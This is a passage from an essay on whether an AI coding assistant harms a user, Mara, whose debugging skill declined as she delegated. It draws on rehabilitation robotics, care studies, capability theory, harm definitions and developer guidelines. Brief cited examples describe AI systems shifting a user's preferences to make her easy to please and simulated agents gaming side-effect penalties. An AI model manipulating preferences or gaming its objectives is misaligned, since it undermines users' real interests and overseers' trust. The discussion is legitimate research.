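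*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) presents a related model in which people choose how much effort to make and effort builds skill. More AI assistance raises productivity at any given level of skill, but it also reduces effort, and the resulting loss of skill can leave long-run productivity lower than before. People split into high-skill and low-skill groups only under further assumptions, including that the AI is sometimes unreliable and that people differ in how well they handle its mistakes. Both papers assume that skill comes from doing the work, so their agreement isn't evidence of how strong the effect is in real programmers.

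### Stroke patients who let the robot lift

Engineers who build rehabilitation robots have faced a version of this problem with physical help. After a stroke, many people have trouble moving one arm, and a robot can support the arm while they practise reaching. The engineers must determine how much of the lifting the robot should do. Wolbrecht, Chan and colleagues (2008), in *Optimizing Compliant, Model-Based Robotic Assistance to Promote Neurorehabilitation*, built a controller that learned this from the patient's movements. Whenever the arm strayed from its target path, the controller adjusted the force it applied at that position. The learned values were supposed to represent the force the patient could not supply.

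Wolbrecht and colleagues tested the robot on 11 people who had had a stroke at least six months earlier. In one experiment, the patients followed a target from side to side 20 times. The robot ended up carrying nearly 100% of the arm's weight, however mild or severe the impairment. Patients who could have done much of the lifting themselves had let the robot do it, which the researchers call slacking. A later paper by the same group, *Comparison of 3D, Assist-as-Needed Robotic Arm/Hand Movement Training Provided with Pneu-WREX* (Reinkensmeyer, Wolbrecht and colleagues, 2012), describes slacking as subconscious and reports that people without a stroke did it too.

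The controller had treated force that patients did not supply as force they could not supply. The mistake persisted because the robot's help kept the results good. If a patient relaxed a little and the arm sagged, the robot added force until the arm was back on target. The robot would have reduced its force if the patient had lifted the arm above the target, but patients had no reason to do that.

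The researchers solved the problem by adding a forgetting term, which makes the robot's force decay continuously. Simplified to a single direction of movement, the rule is

change in help = k × error − help/τ

where k sets how strongly the robot reacts to errors and τ how slowly it forgets. Without the last term, the help stops changing as soon as the error is gone, even if it is far more than the patient needs. With it, the help keeps shrinking until small errors appear. The patient can then work harder, and if they can't, the errors bring the help back. The help settles where the two terms balance, so some error always remains, and it is larger for people who need more help.

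To choose the rate of forgetting, Wolbrecht and colleagues asked pilot participants to stay completely passive and increased the rate until the robot could no longer move their arm to the target. They then used the highest rate at which it still could, so even a patient who contributed nothing would reach the target.

With the forgetting term on, the robot's force varied with the severity of the impairment, and patients with milder impairments did more of the lifting themselves. The average error was larger than before but stayed under 2 centimetres. In another version of the test, patients relaxed for the first five movements and then began to try. The robot reduced its force substantially only if the forgetting term was on; otherwise it kept supporting them as if they were still limp.

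The 2008 experiments did not test whether patients recover better with less help. In the 2012 trial, Reinkensmeyer and colleagues randomly assigned people with long-standing arm weakness to 24 hours of training, either mainly with the forgetting robot or mainly with conventional exercises at a table. Among the 26 people they analysed, the robot group gained 3.0 points on a 66-point scale of arm movement and the conventional group gained 0.9. If the robot had no advantage, a difference at least this large in its favour would occur by chance about 7% of the time. The gains were small. No group trained with the same robot without forgetting, so the trial can't show that preventing slacking caused the difference.

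A person who contributes less when help is available may be able to contribute more, but an assistant like Mara's will miss this if it changes its estimate of their ability only after they fail. Slacking differs from skill loss, though, because the patients' effort returned as soon as the robot reduced its help, whereas a lost skill takes practice to regain.

### Care staff and the residents they helped

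Human helpers can make the same mistake. Around 1980, the psychologist Margret Baltes and her colleagues observed nursing home staff helping residents wash and dress in the morning. They recorded whether residents acted independently, for example by washing their own face, or dependently, by waiting or asking for someone to do it. They also recorded whether staff supported independence, supported dependence, or did not respond.

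In *Etiology of dependence in older nursing home residents during morning care*, Barton, Baltes and Orzech (1980) observed 17 staff and 36 residents over 23 days and recorded 1,428 actions. Residents acted independently more often than they did anything else, but staff most often supported dependence. Even when a resident had just done something independently, staff were more likely to support dependence than independence.

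In *Independence and Dependence in Self-Care Behaviors in Nursing Home Residents*, Baltes, Burgess and Stewart (1980) observed six staff members and 48 residents for an hour each morning over 11 days. Staff usually ignored residents' independent acts but almost always responded to dependent acts by supporting the dependence. A replication, *On the social ecology of dependence and independence*, observed 40 residents on three occasions, three months apart, and found the same pattern.

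Baltes and her colleagues interpreted this as reinforcement. If people do more of what others reward, staff who respond only to dependence will tend to encourage it. *The distinctiveness of human aging II*, a later article, describes further work by Baltes and Hans-Werner Wahl on "dependency-support scripts", in which caregivers treat older people as needing help whether or not they do. The article adds that this treatment can create the need for help.

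These observations are much stronger evidence of how staff behaved than of how that behaviour affected residents. The researchers did not change how staff responded, so we can't tell how much independence residents lost because of those responses. The replication found that residents' behaviour was very stable from one occasion to the next, which does not suggest that they were rapidly becoming dependent, although the effect may have occurred before the study began. Barton and colleagues suggested that residents kept acting independently for their own reasons or because people other than staff encouraged them.

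The same habit may appear in the COACH trial. By the published averages, the residents with moderate dementia completed about 46 more steps without human help in their COACH sessions than in the same number of caregiver sessions, but they completed only 25 steps in direct response to a prompt from the device. They may have acted on some prompts late. The caregiver, who was in the room only during the caregiver sessions, may also have been helping with steps the residents could have done alone.

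The comparison with Mara is imperfect, because a lonely person values attention from staff for its own sake, while an assistant rewards Mara mainly by saving her time. Even so, an assistant could repeat the pattern. When she pastes in an error message and asks for a fix, she gets a finished patch in seconds. If she starts to work it out herself, the assistant may complete the fix before she has finished thinking, or it may do nothing, so either way she is rewarded more for asking than for trying.

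### What the assistant owes Mara if she has declined

If Mara really has lost ability, the assistant is obliged to restore her aided empowerment. For bugs that she hands over, this happens almost automatically when the service returns. It is harder for tasks she still has to do herself, such as judging whether a patch is safe to install. The assistant may need to explain more about those tasks than it did a year ago.

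If practice won't bring her ability back, she will also need some other support when the assistant is down, perhaps written instructions for the most common faults or a colleague she can call. COACH had a caregiver in the hallway for the same reason.

The assistant also has to keep testing whether less help would do, because its first reading may have been wrong, and if it helps too much, the task still gets done and the mistake goes unnoticed. To find the least help that is enough, it could work like COACH, which starts with little or nothing and adds detail when the person gets stuck, or like the stroke robot, which keeps reducing its help until errors appear. Since Mara already delegates nearly everything, her assistant would mostly have to reduce its help, for instance by offering a diagnosis and leaving the fix to her.

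Such reductions caused the stroke patients only a small tracking error, but a bug that Mara fails to fix could take down a customer's system. The assistant should therefore reduce its help where a failure would do little harm and she has time to recover from it, and be ready to step in as quickly as the robot did. If she copes, it should raise its estimate of her ability and keep its help at the lower level.

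If she doesn't cope, the right response depends on whether she improves over several attempts. Someone out of practice should improve with repetition, while someone with a lasting impairment may not improve at all. After repeated failures, the assistant should test less often, because the tests are then mostly a burden. It should also be prepared for her to need more help than before, as the woman with severe dementia did by the end of the COACH trial.

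## Reading the drop as chosen delegation

If Mara chose to delegate and accepted the lower score, the assistant has no impairment to compensate for or correct. But its logs record only what she did, and whether she chose it depends on what else she could have done.

Sen's capability approach, which partly inspired Heitzig and Potham's measure of power, starts from this difference. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen’s Capability Approach*, a person who is fasting and a person who is starving may be equally malnourished, but only the one fasting could eat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* defines capabilities as what people can do or be if they so choose, and functionings as the capabilities they have realised, so the two people have the same functioning but different capabilities.

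In Sen's terms, Mara is fasting if she can still debug but finds it tedious, and closer to starving if she is rusty, at least when it comes to debugging on her own. Her logs look the same in both cases, so the assistant shouldn't judge her situation by her behaviour alone. Sen's distinction doesn't settle which capability matters, though. If Mara cares about having working code, she could get it all year in either case, as long as the assistant was running. But she may have lost something if she cares about being able to fix the code herself.

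The example is also harder to apply to delegation because the ability to choose can fade gradually. Someone who skips food for a day can eat whenever they like, but after several weeks they can't safely go straight back to normal meals. In the first month, Mara could have taken her bugs back and fixed 80% of them. By the time of the outage, she could fix only 50% and would have needed some practice to return to her old level. If most of her knowledge survives, as the Bjorks' theory suggests, she is somewhere between fasting and starving.

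In the first month, she delegated when she had an 80% chance of fixing a bug herself. In the last month, her chance may have been only 50%. The assistant should therefore treat the early delegations in her logs as better evidence of what she wants than the later ones, even though the later ones are more recent.

### The case for letting a skill go

Someone who thinks Mara has lost nothing important could argue as follows:

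1. Her time is limited, and the hours she spends keeping one skill are hours she can't spend on another.
2. The assistant is reliable enough that she will rarely need to fix these bugs alone.
3. She values working code more than the ability to produce it.
4. People may let their own skills go.

On this reading, her ability did fall, but the atrophy is part of a good trade and she is not worse off for it.

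Calculators are the usual precedent. Work Shift's *AI Can’t Augment What It Erodes*, which otherwise warns about AI's effect on skills, concedes that many studies were generally reassuring after critics warned that calculators would destroy arithmetic ability in schools. But calculators almost never give wrong answers or go down, and pupils who have them usually still learn arithmetic. Rao's *‘Deskilling’* quotes a more general version of the argument from The Atlantic, which asks people to resist "the tug of sentimentality" about hard-won abilities that have become obsolete.

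People also relied on each other's knowledge long before they had software. In the 1980s the psychologist Daniel Wegner described what he called transactive memory, in which couples and groups divide up what they need to remember. One partner remembers the birthdays, the other remembers how the boiler works, and each knows whom to ask. Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Wegner extended the idea to computers in *Google Effects on Memory* (2011). They had people type trivia statements into a computer, and those who expected the computer to save the statements later recalled fewer of them than those who expected it to erase them. In another of their experiments, people were better at remembering which folder held a statement than at remembering the statement. (A replication project in 2018 failed to reproduce a different experiment from the same paper, so the results need some caution.)

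On this view, Mara and her assistant form a system with more knowledge than she had alone, and forgetting makes room for other things. Knowing where to find a fact is nearly as good as knowing it, but this is less true of skills, since knowing who can fix a bug doesn't tell you whether they have fixed it. A couple's shared memory also fails when one partner leaves.

### Limited time and a reliable tool

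Mara doesn't have time to keep every skill, but that doesn't mean she lacked the time to keep this one. Occasional practice appears to slow the loss, at least for the motor skills in Tatel's analysis. If she had handled five of her 50 bugs a month herself, at 20 minutes each, she would have spent less than two hours a month on them. Nobody knows whether five would have been enough. The defender can answer that how she spends those two hours is still her choice, and that she would have to make the same calculation for every other skill she is letting go.

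The argument requires more reliable AI for some kinds of work than for others. Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024), in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, grant that a loss of human skill may matter little where AI performs close to optimally. They expect medicine to be different because it presents problems that are new to every AI system, such as a new virus. They also cite research on older kinds of automation, which found that under heavy workloads, automated aids hurt performance when their accuracy fell below about 70%. Some people kept relying on aids so inaccurate that they would have done better alone. Mara's heavy use of the assistant is therefore poor evidence that it deserves her trust, though an assistant that fixes 90% of her bugs does better than she ever did.

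If outages are rare, Mara's lost skill hardly changes the overall share of bugs that get fixed. But that figure doesn't reflect that an outage affects everyone who uses the same service at once. If her colleagues have also delegated for a year, she can't fall back on them, and the bugs that arrive that day may be urgent.

She may also need the skill while the assistant is working, to check its patches. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* uses the term "mis-skilling", from Berzin and Topol, for the distorted competence people acquire when they absorb an AI system's mistakes. One sign is a clinician abandoning a correct judgement after bad advice from the AI. The defender can reply that checking and fixing are separate skills, and that Mara could keep the first while letting the second go. That is probably right for bugs that a good set of tests would catch. For other bugs, she may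 have to understand the fault to see that a patch only hides it.

### Unnoticed decay and small choices

The argument so far rests on the assumption that Mara knew what she was giving up. Macnamara and colleagues suggest that AI users often won't know this. Someone who gives up a task altogether can see that they are out of practice, but a surgeon who keeps operating with an AI assistant sees one successful operation after another and has no reason to wonder how the next would go without it.

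Their paper is a theoretical argument, and in 2024 they knew of no research on how AI assistants affect users' skills. Their closest evidence is from aviation, where Casner and colleagues tested pilots who had trained to fly by hand and then spent most of their careers with heavy automation. The pilots' skills at scanning the instruments and controlling the plane were rusty but largely intact. They had become much worse at keeping track of where the plane was, working out what came next, and recognising and handling instrument failures. A programmer could decline in a similar way. If Mara still types quickly and finds her way around the code, she might not realise that she has become slower to see why something is failing.

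There is little later evidence on whether people notice that they are losing skill. Communications of the ACM describes a 2025 survey of knowledge workers by Microsoft Research and Hank Lee, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon. The workers said that AI made tasks feel easier, while the researchers found that they were handing problem-solving over to it. Work that feels easy could lead people to overestimate their skill, but a survey can't show whether their skill fell. The Polish colonoscopy study was retrospective, so it can't show whether the doctors had noticed a change.

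The defender can fairly reply that, by Macnamara and colleagues' reasoning, Mara is better placed than the surgeon to notice her loss of skill, because she handed over whole bugs and knows she hardly fixed any herself. She may have underestimated the loss, but the outage has now shown her roughly how large it is. If she sees the two scores and goes back to delegating, ignorance is no longer a good reason to doubt her choice, though it is still a reason to doubt the choices she made during the year.

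Even a well-informed person can lose a skill without ever deciding to. Mara made about 600 choices during the year, one per bug, but never chose whether to keep the skill. Suppose each delegation saved her ten minutes, or 100 hours in total. Spread over 600 bugs, a loss of 30 percentage points is 0.05 points per bug, which nobody would notice. Whether the choices were good depends on how much practice she would need to regain the skill, if she wants it back. If she needs 40 hours, each delegation saved her ten minutes and added four minutes of later practice. If she needs 150 hours, each one added 15 minutes, a net loss of five minutes that looked like a saving at the time.

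Without measured recovery times, we can't say which case is more realistic. An average loss per bug is also misleading, because Mara's first few delegations probably did almost no harm and the damage came from delegating nearly all of her bugs. The defender would say that people handle this kind of problem all the time. Someone who buys coffee every day can look at a year's spending and decide whether it was worth it. That seems right to me for money, because the bank provides the total, but nobody adds up her delegations unless the assistant does.

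### Preferences that follow ability

Suppose Mara sees the total and says she never liked debugging anyway. Her remark would support the premise that she values the result more than the skill, but she might be saying it because debugging has become hard for her.

The social theorist Jon Elster discussed such cases in *Sour Grapes* (1983) as adaptive preferences, meaning wants that have shifted to fit what a person can get. If the assistant treats Mara's present wishes as final, it may be respecting a preference that its own help produced. Her contentment would not settle the question under Sen's approach either, because happiness matters but is not the only thing that could matter in judging how well someone is doing.

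Almost every preference adapts to circumstances. A person who gives up the piano to raise children may stop missing it, and few people would call that a defect. Mara's earlier pride in her debugging might also have been an adaptation, to a job that gave her no alternative. If an assistant could dismiss any wish because circumstances had shaped it, it could justify overriding anything Mara said.

Elster did not object when people deliberately train themselves to want what they can have. He suggested that a preference that reverses when the old option returns is more likely to be an adaptation than something the person has learned. Mara's assistant may have simpler evidence in her old messages. If she complained about debugging before she began delegating it, when she could still fix 80% of the bugs, her dislike did not come from losing the skill.

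### Choices made at work

Mara's employer may also have made much of the choice for her. In *AI Deskilling is a Structural Problem*, Avigail Ferdman (2025) argues against treating deskilling as a failure of individual willpower. She argues that people develop their capacities largely in response to their social and material environment, and that a poor environment weakens those capacities however determined they are. She calls such environments "capacity-hostile" and uses AI personal assistants as her case study.

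A workplace can become like this without anyone giving an order. If most of Mara's team delegates, the manager will come to set deadlines by their pace, and someone who insists on fixing her own bugs will miss them. Each of her colleagues may have chosen freely, but together they have made it hard for Mara to choose anything else. *Identification and control of potential occupational safety and health hazards*, a review of the risks AI poses to workers, adds that people with little or no control over how they work may see their skills degrade and narrow, and may be unprepared to step in when the AI fails.

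The defender can point out that employers have always decided which tools people use and paid them for complying. An accountant who uses the firm's software has not suffered an injustice, and Mara can practise in her own time or look for another job. Ferdman is also mainly concerned with core human capacities such as thinking, creating and willing, and skill with one class of bugs is far from those. But this reply changes what the delegation reading claims. If the manager's deadlines explain the delegation, the employer decided that the skill was not worth keeping, and the assistant can't treat Mara's logs as a record of what she wanted.

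### People who depend on the skill

The premise that people may let their own skills go is most plausible when only they would be harmed, but a doctor's loss of skill can also harm patients, who did not agree to it. If the fall in the Polish study was real and the AI caused it, then for every 1,000 patients examined without AI, doctors would find no adenoma in about 60 in whom they would previously have found at least one. The evidence for such a loss is still slight, since the search behind *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study with direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI, the Polish one.

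A defender of delegation would count all the patients. The less experienced doctors in the Norwegian study found polyps more often with the AI than they had before it was introduced, and a patient has no obvious reason to care whether the doctor or the software spots a growth. If that gain is larger than the loss on days without AI, patients as a whole do better. The hospital could also have a few doctors keep practicing without AI for emergencies, instead of asking all of them to maintain the skill.

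This is a good reply where an institution makes such arrangements. It doesn't show that each doctor may decide alone, because no one doctor can guarantee that enough others will keep the skill. Most of Mara's bugs are less serious, but if she is the only person on call when a hospital's booking system fails, her colleagues and the patients have a stake in what she can do unaided. She can give up her own interest in the skill, but that doesn't release her from her duty to them.

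### What developers tell their assistants

Two companies that develop AI assistants address reliance in their published descriptions of how they want their models to behave. In *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks its Claude models not to foster reliance on themselves when this isn't in a person's genuine interest. It considers reliance acceptable if it is the kind a person "would endorse on reflection". In an example close to Mara's case, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it. The situation changes if the person has said that they want to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that the dependence isn't good for them.

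Anthropic asks Claude to consider people's long-term flourishing, but describes paternalism and moralising as disrespectful. It wants Claude to respect users' right to decide about "things within their own life and purview". If a user wants a bug fixed in a way that Claude thinks is wrong, Claude can say so but should try to fix it that way.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI, 2026) announced a new version on 29 October 2026, organised around five values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), one of these is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. For Mara, this could support either giving her a finished patch, which frees her to act on other plans, or teaching her to debug, which would make her better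 able to act without the model.

The new text is clearer about who decides. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that a model risks paternalism if it privately decides what someone "really" wants. The model may help a user reconsider, for example before sending an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as one the user has already made.

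Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes how this works when a person has given a standing instruction, using the example of a user who has asked the model to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse. If the user later asks for a chocolate dessert, the model should ask one question and place the order if the user confirms the exception. If the user wants cupcakes for their child's class, it should ask nothing, since they weren't worried about that kind of order. Similarly, if Mara had told the assistant to make her fix one bug a day herself, it could ask once when she tried to hand that bug over, and then follow her answer.

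Mowshowitz complains that the answers to many of the new examples are too obvious to help with difficult cases. The sweets example is easy because it concerns a single exception. If Mara confirms an exception every working day for a year, the assistant will have followed the guidance each time, and she will have lost the skill she asked it to help her keep. A better assistant would at some point ask her about the instruction itself, not just about that day's bug.

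Both companies present these documents as aims. Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution, and OpenAI says its models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec, as Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports. The documents are therefore evidence of what the developers think a good assistant would do, not of how current assistants treat someone like Mara.

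### What she would endorse on reflection

Anthropic's standard is a sensible starting point. It lets people rely on an assistant without justifying themselves, and it rules out dependence they would regret if they understood it. It also explains why Mara's case differs from that of a student who asked to learn programming but keeps requesting finished answers.

The standard is harder to apply to a decision that extends over a year, because people's verdicts change. At the start, Mara might have endorsed the arrangement. During the outage, with customers waiting, she might have called it the worst decision of her career. A week later, with the service back and a year of other work to show for it, she might endorse it again. The standard includes no rule for choosing among these verdicts. The one during the outage is informed by experience, but it gives a rare event too much weight. A calm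 judgement after she has seen both scores seems best, although by then any loss has already happened.

Reflection also requires facts that were unavailable when Mara began to delegate. Neither she nor the assistant could have known that she would fall to 50%, or whether getting back to 80% would take a week or six months. She could have endorsed taking a risk of unknown size, but that is a weaker form of consent than endorsing the result. If her preferences have adapted, reflecting may just reaffirm them. Ferdman's argument also suggests that a person can reflect well and still have no realistic alternative at work.

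The word "would" also requires the assistant to predict what Mara would say. OpenAI's caution about predicted decisions is useful here. The assistant can use its prediction to judge whether a question is worth asking, but should leave the answer to her. A drop from 80% to 50% is enough to justify mentioning it, but not enough to infer that her dependence is bad for her, since someone content to delegate could have the same scores.

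### What the assistant owes Mara if she chose to delegate

If Mara chose to delegate, the assistant should do the work promptly and well. It shouldn't slow down, leave deliberate gaps or attach a lesson to every patch to make her practise. Any of these would use up the time she was trying to save, and doing so without telling her would also be deceptive. The assistant also shouldn't hold back on the grounds that society needs more people who can debug. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, not one it wants its models to pursue autonomously.

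The assistant should also keep Mara informed, since she needs to know what her choice involves to make it well. At the start, it could warn her that people tend to lose skills they don't use and that nobody can predict how much she would lose. After the outage, it could give her the two scores, the number of bugs she had attempted alone that year, and the reasons the lower score might understate her ability. It needs to update her only when there is something new to report. It should give the figures to Mara and not to her manager, who might use them against her, unless other people's safety depends on what she can do.

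Third, the assistant owes her a way to regain the skill. It can write patches that a person could follow, and save a short explanation of each fault where she can read it later if she wants. It can also set aside suitable bugs for practice if she asks. This takes some of the assistant's time and very little of hers. It also keeps her closer to the person who is fasting, because she could have the skill again if she chose to.

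When the assistant should warn her depends on how easily she could regain the skill. If she could recover it in a week, the assistant can reasonably wait until her skill has dropped. If recovery might take months, or if she is likely to leave the skill unused for so long that she would have to relearn it from scratch, the assistant should warn her before she starts delegating, so that she can choose to keep fixing a few of the bugs herself.

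## Reading the drop as harm the assistant caused

Whether the assistant's help harmed Mara depends on the baseline we compare her present situation with. From here on, I assume that her ability really is 0.50 and that the outage score wasn't just the result of a bad day.

### Two definitions of harm

Philosophers most often define harm by comparison: an event harms a person if she would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this idea into a formula. They pick a default action, work out how much better off the person would have been under it, and count zero if she would have been no better off:

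harm = average of max(0, U(default) − U(actual))

Here U measures how good the outcome is for the person, and the average is over the ways things might have gone under the default.

This differs from an average effect. In their example, a disease kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, while another cures 80% and kills 20%. Either way 80% survive, but only the second treatment does harm, because 10% of the patients who receive it die when they would have lived untreated. Similarly, if an assistant raised the unaided scores of half its users by ten points and lowered those of the other half by ten, the average would stay the same, but half of its users would be worse off.

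Someone still has to choose the default. Richens and colleagues suggest using a placebo as the default when judging a drug, and standard clinical practice when judging a negligent doctor. If Alice decides not to give Bob a set of golf clubs, she does him no harm, because by default she keeps them. But if she is a shop clerk and Bob has already paid, the default is that she hands them over, so withholding them harms him.

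Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default level of well-being instead of a default action. On their definition, an event harms a person if it leaves them below that level and causes this outcome instead of a better one. A customer who doesn't tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a country where nobody expects a tip. They don't offer a rule for setting the level, which they consider an advantage because people who disagree about harm can then see what they disagree about.

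### Four baselines for Mara

The table compares Mara's present ability with four alternatives. All the figures are invented, like the rest of her case.

| Baseline | Her ability under it | Loss against it |
|---|---|---|
| Her own past | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| A year with no assistant | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| An assistant that gave hints first | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| A rival that would have done the same | 0.50 | 0 |

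On these figures, she would have lost 6 of the 30 points anyway, perhaps because her team moved to unfamiliar code. Another 4 come from having any help, even from an assistant that gave hints before patches. The remaining 20 come from this assistant's habit of delivering finished patches.

Mara's past performance is the easiest baseline because it is the only one anyone measured. But comparing her with it counts the 6 points she would have lost without the assistant as harm the assistant caused. The Polish colonoscopy study has the same weakness, since the patients changed along with the doctors' use of AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that an earlier randomised trial found no detection benefit from the same class of AI, which makes it harder to explain why doctors would have come to depend on it.

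Judging an assistant against the past could also make it behave badly. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) studied simulated agents that lose reward for changing their surroundings. When the penalty compared the present with the starting state, an agent would take sushi off a conveyor belt before a customer could eat it. An assistant that had to keep Mara at her old score might likewise keep pressing her to fix bugs after she had decided to move into design.

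Comparing what happened with a year without an assistant excludes the changes that would have happened anyway, but nobody observed such a year, so someone has to estimate it. The estimate also depends on whether only Mara or everyone goes without an assistant. The figure of 0.74 is based on everyone going without, in which case she would have carried on much as before. If only Mara had lacked one, her colleagues would have set a pace she couldn't match, and she might have changed jobs.

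This baseline creates a different bad incentive if the penalty covers every change, not only losses. In another simulation by Krakovna and colleagues, an agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the agent could reduce its later penalties by putting the vase back after collecting the reward. An assistant with this kind of penalty would have a reason to undo anything it had taught Mara. The formula by Richens and colleagues avoids the problem because it counts improvements as benefits.

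The comparison with hints is about what the developer could have done better. Beckers and colleagues describe a similar dispute over a self-driving car. The car detects a stationary vehicle ahead and steers into the safety fence, injuring its driver, Bob. The manufacturer had given the car two options, hitting the fence or doing nothing, and doing nothing would have injured Bob more. The manufacturer ruled out an alert because it allows drivers ten seconds to react and the crash was eight seconds away. Bob says he could have steered around the vehicle if he had been warned.

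If the manufacturer's two options are the only ones, the car harmed Bob but did not "strictly" harm him, because the alternative was worse. If the car could also have alerted him, and Bob is right about his driving, it strictly harmed him. Similarly, a developer might say that its assistant could only fix a bug or leave it broken, and Mara could reply that it could also have given her a hint by pointing to the fault.

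This comparison is problematic because we can always imagine a better assistant. If we compare Mara's result with the 0.90 she would have reached with a brilliant tutor, her loss is 0.40. A reasonable limit is to consider only designs that the developer could have offered at the time and that she would have used. If she would have switched the hints off on the first day, the version with hints is the wrong baseline for her.

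### The rival that would have done the same

The comparison with a rival is somewhat realistic. If this assistant had refused to write finished patches, Mara might have used another one that did, and she would still have ended the year at 0.50. But if she had used the rival, its developer could have offered the same excuse. By that reasoning, no developer could ever be at fault.

Philosophers call this pre-emption. In an example that Beckers and colleagues discuss, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before being hit by a cannonball that would have killed him anyway. The heart attack still killed him. Their definition gets this right by considering what would have happened without the heart attack while holding fixed that the cannonball did not kill him. Richens and colleagues reach a similar verdict on a thief who robs Bob just before another thief would have, by leaving out the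 first theft's effect on the second thief. If we hold fixed that Mara did not use the rival, then without this assistant she would be at 0.74, and her loss is 0.24 again.

A harder case is overdetermination, where two causes are at work and either would have been enough. Suppose Mara used two assistants all year, and either one alone would have taken away her practice. If we remove one and hold her use of the other fixed, she still loses her practice. Under Beckers and colleagues' definition of causation, neither assistant is a cause by itself, but the two together are. So the developers harmed her jointly, although neither can be singled out.

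Holding facts fixed can also give the wrong answer. Richens and colleagues describe an officer who does not swim out to a drowning soldier. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer tries to save him, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. They argue that the definition by Beckers and colleagues wrongly counts the officer's decision as harmful, because it allows us to hold fixed that the first sharpshooter never fired. We therefore need to judge which facts to hold fixed.

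A developer that copied the rival's design to keep customers shouldn't be able to use the rival as an excuse, because then any practice would count as harmless once the whole industry adopted it. But the rival is still relevant to what the assistant should do next, because refusing to give Mara a patch won't protect her skill if she would just get one elsewhere.

### When the assistant also changes what she wants

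The same choice of baseline comes up when an AI system changes people's preferences. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine a woman who asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. An assistant trained to maximise her later satisfaction could learn to soothe her worries about her health, leaving her content to eat badly. Whether it served her well depends on whether we judge it by her original preferences or her later ones.

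Carroll and colleagues define a system's influence on a person's preferences by comparing them with what they would have become if the system had done nothing, a baseline much like the year with no assistant. They compare eight objectives such a system might pursue and find faults in all of them. Serving people's initial preferences can lock them into views they would have outgrown. Serving their final preferences rewards the system for making them easy to please. Serving the preferences they would have developed without the system avoids some of these problems, but rules out helping them develop better ones.

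An earlier paper, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), uses a recommender that makes random suggestions as its neutral comparison, and acknowledges that this will penalise some safe systems.

One of the eight objectives allows only policies that every version of the person would like at least as much as having no system. Suppose Mara at the start of the year would have given up 4 points of skill for the hours saved, but not 24, and Mara now hardly cares about the skill. Finished patches fail this test because the earlier Mara would rather have had no assistant. Hints pass because both versions of her prefer them to having no assistant. Carroll and colleagues warn that in many settings the only policy that passes is to do nothing.

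Skill is easier to judge than preference in one way. We can measure Mara's success rate when she works alone without choosing between her old and new preferences, but there may be no neutral way to measure whether the new ones are better. Even so, how much the 24-point drop matters depends on what she wants, and the assistant may have changed that too.

### Whether the finished work makes up for the loss

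Suppose that without the assistant Mara's rate would have slipped steadily from 0.80 to 0.74, so that she would have fixed about 77% of the year's 600 bugs. With it, 90% got fixed, which is 78 more. If 50 bugs arrived during the outage, she fixed 25 of them, 12 fewer than she would have fixed at 0.74. That leaves her 66 bugs ahead, not counting the hours she saved. Philosophers who use the counterfactual account usually ask whether someone is worse off on balance, and by this count Mara is not.

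An example from Richens and colleagues gives a reason to resist this conclusion. A thief takes money from Bob's account, and a colleague of his replaces it out of pity. Bob has lost nothing overall, but the theft still harmed him. However, that example has two agents, while Mara's gain and loss both came from the same patches.

Mara's case is closer to a rescue. In an example by the philosopher Seana Shiffrin, Veronica breaks Betty's arm while pulling her out of a fast river. Beckers and colleagues argue that if Veronica could only break the arm or let Betty drown, the rescue did no harm. If a gentler rescue was possible, whether Veronica harmed Betty depends on whether Betty could reasonably expect to come out uninjured. By the same reasoning, the finished work makes up for the 4 points Mara would have lost with any help, but not for the 20 she would have kept with hints.

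The developer can reply that hints take time. At a minute each, 600 hints would have taken ten hours, and Mara might not think 20 points of skill worth the time. But if finished patches saved her 100 hours over the year, ten hours would be a small part of that. Richens and colleagues found an even better tradeoff in a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, where a lower dose reduced expected harm by 90% and the drug's effect by only 2%. Nobody has measured the equivalent tradeoff for coding assistants.

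They also propose giving harm extra weight in decisions. If we count the year and the outage separately, Mara gained 78 fixes and lost 12. An assistant would have to weigh the losses more than 6.5 times as heavily as the gains to conclude that she would be better off without its help. The extra weight is therefore a much stronger argument for helping differently than for not helping.

Gains also offset a loss only if the same person gets both. Mara's employer got most of the value of the extra fixes, but she is the one who may fail a technical interview. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), a study of radiation oncology staff, calls this kind of trade "use-now, pay-later" because people work more efficiently now but lose expertise later. Staff described losing sharpness in planning treatments by hand, and one physicist sometimes doubted their own judgement even when they disagreed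 with the AI. This is weak evidence of how much skill anyone lost, since it comes from the workers' own accounts and an informal exercise in which a couple of them planned a treatment without AI.

### Whether consent cancels the harm

If Mara agreed to the arrangement and understood it well enough for her agreement to count, then on one view there was no harm. Beckers and colleagues allow for something like this when they discuss a doctor who ends the life of a patient in great pain. They treat the disagreement about whether this is harm as a disagreement about the default. If Mara's choice sets the level of skill she can expect, she hasn't fallen below it.

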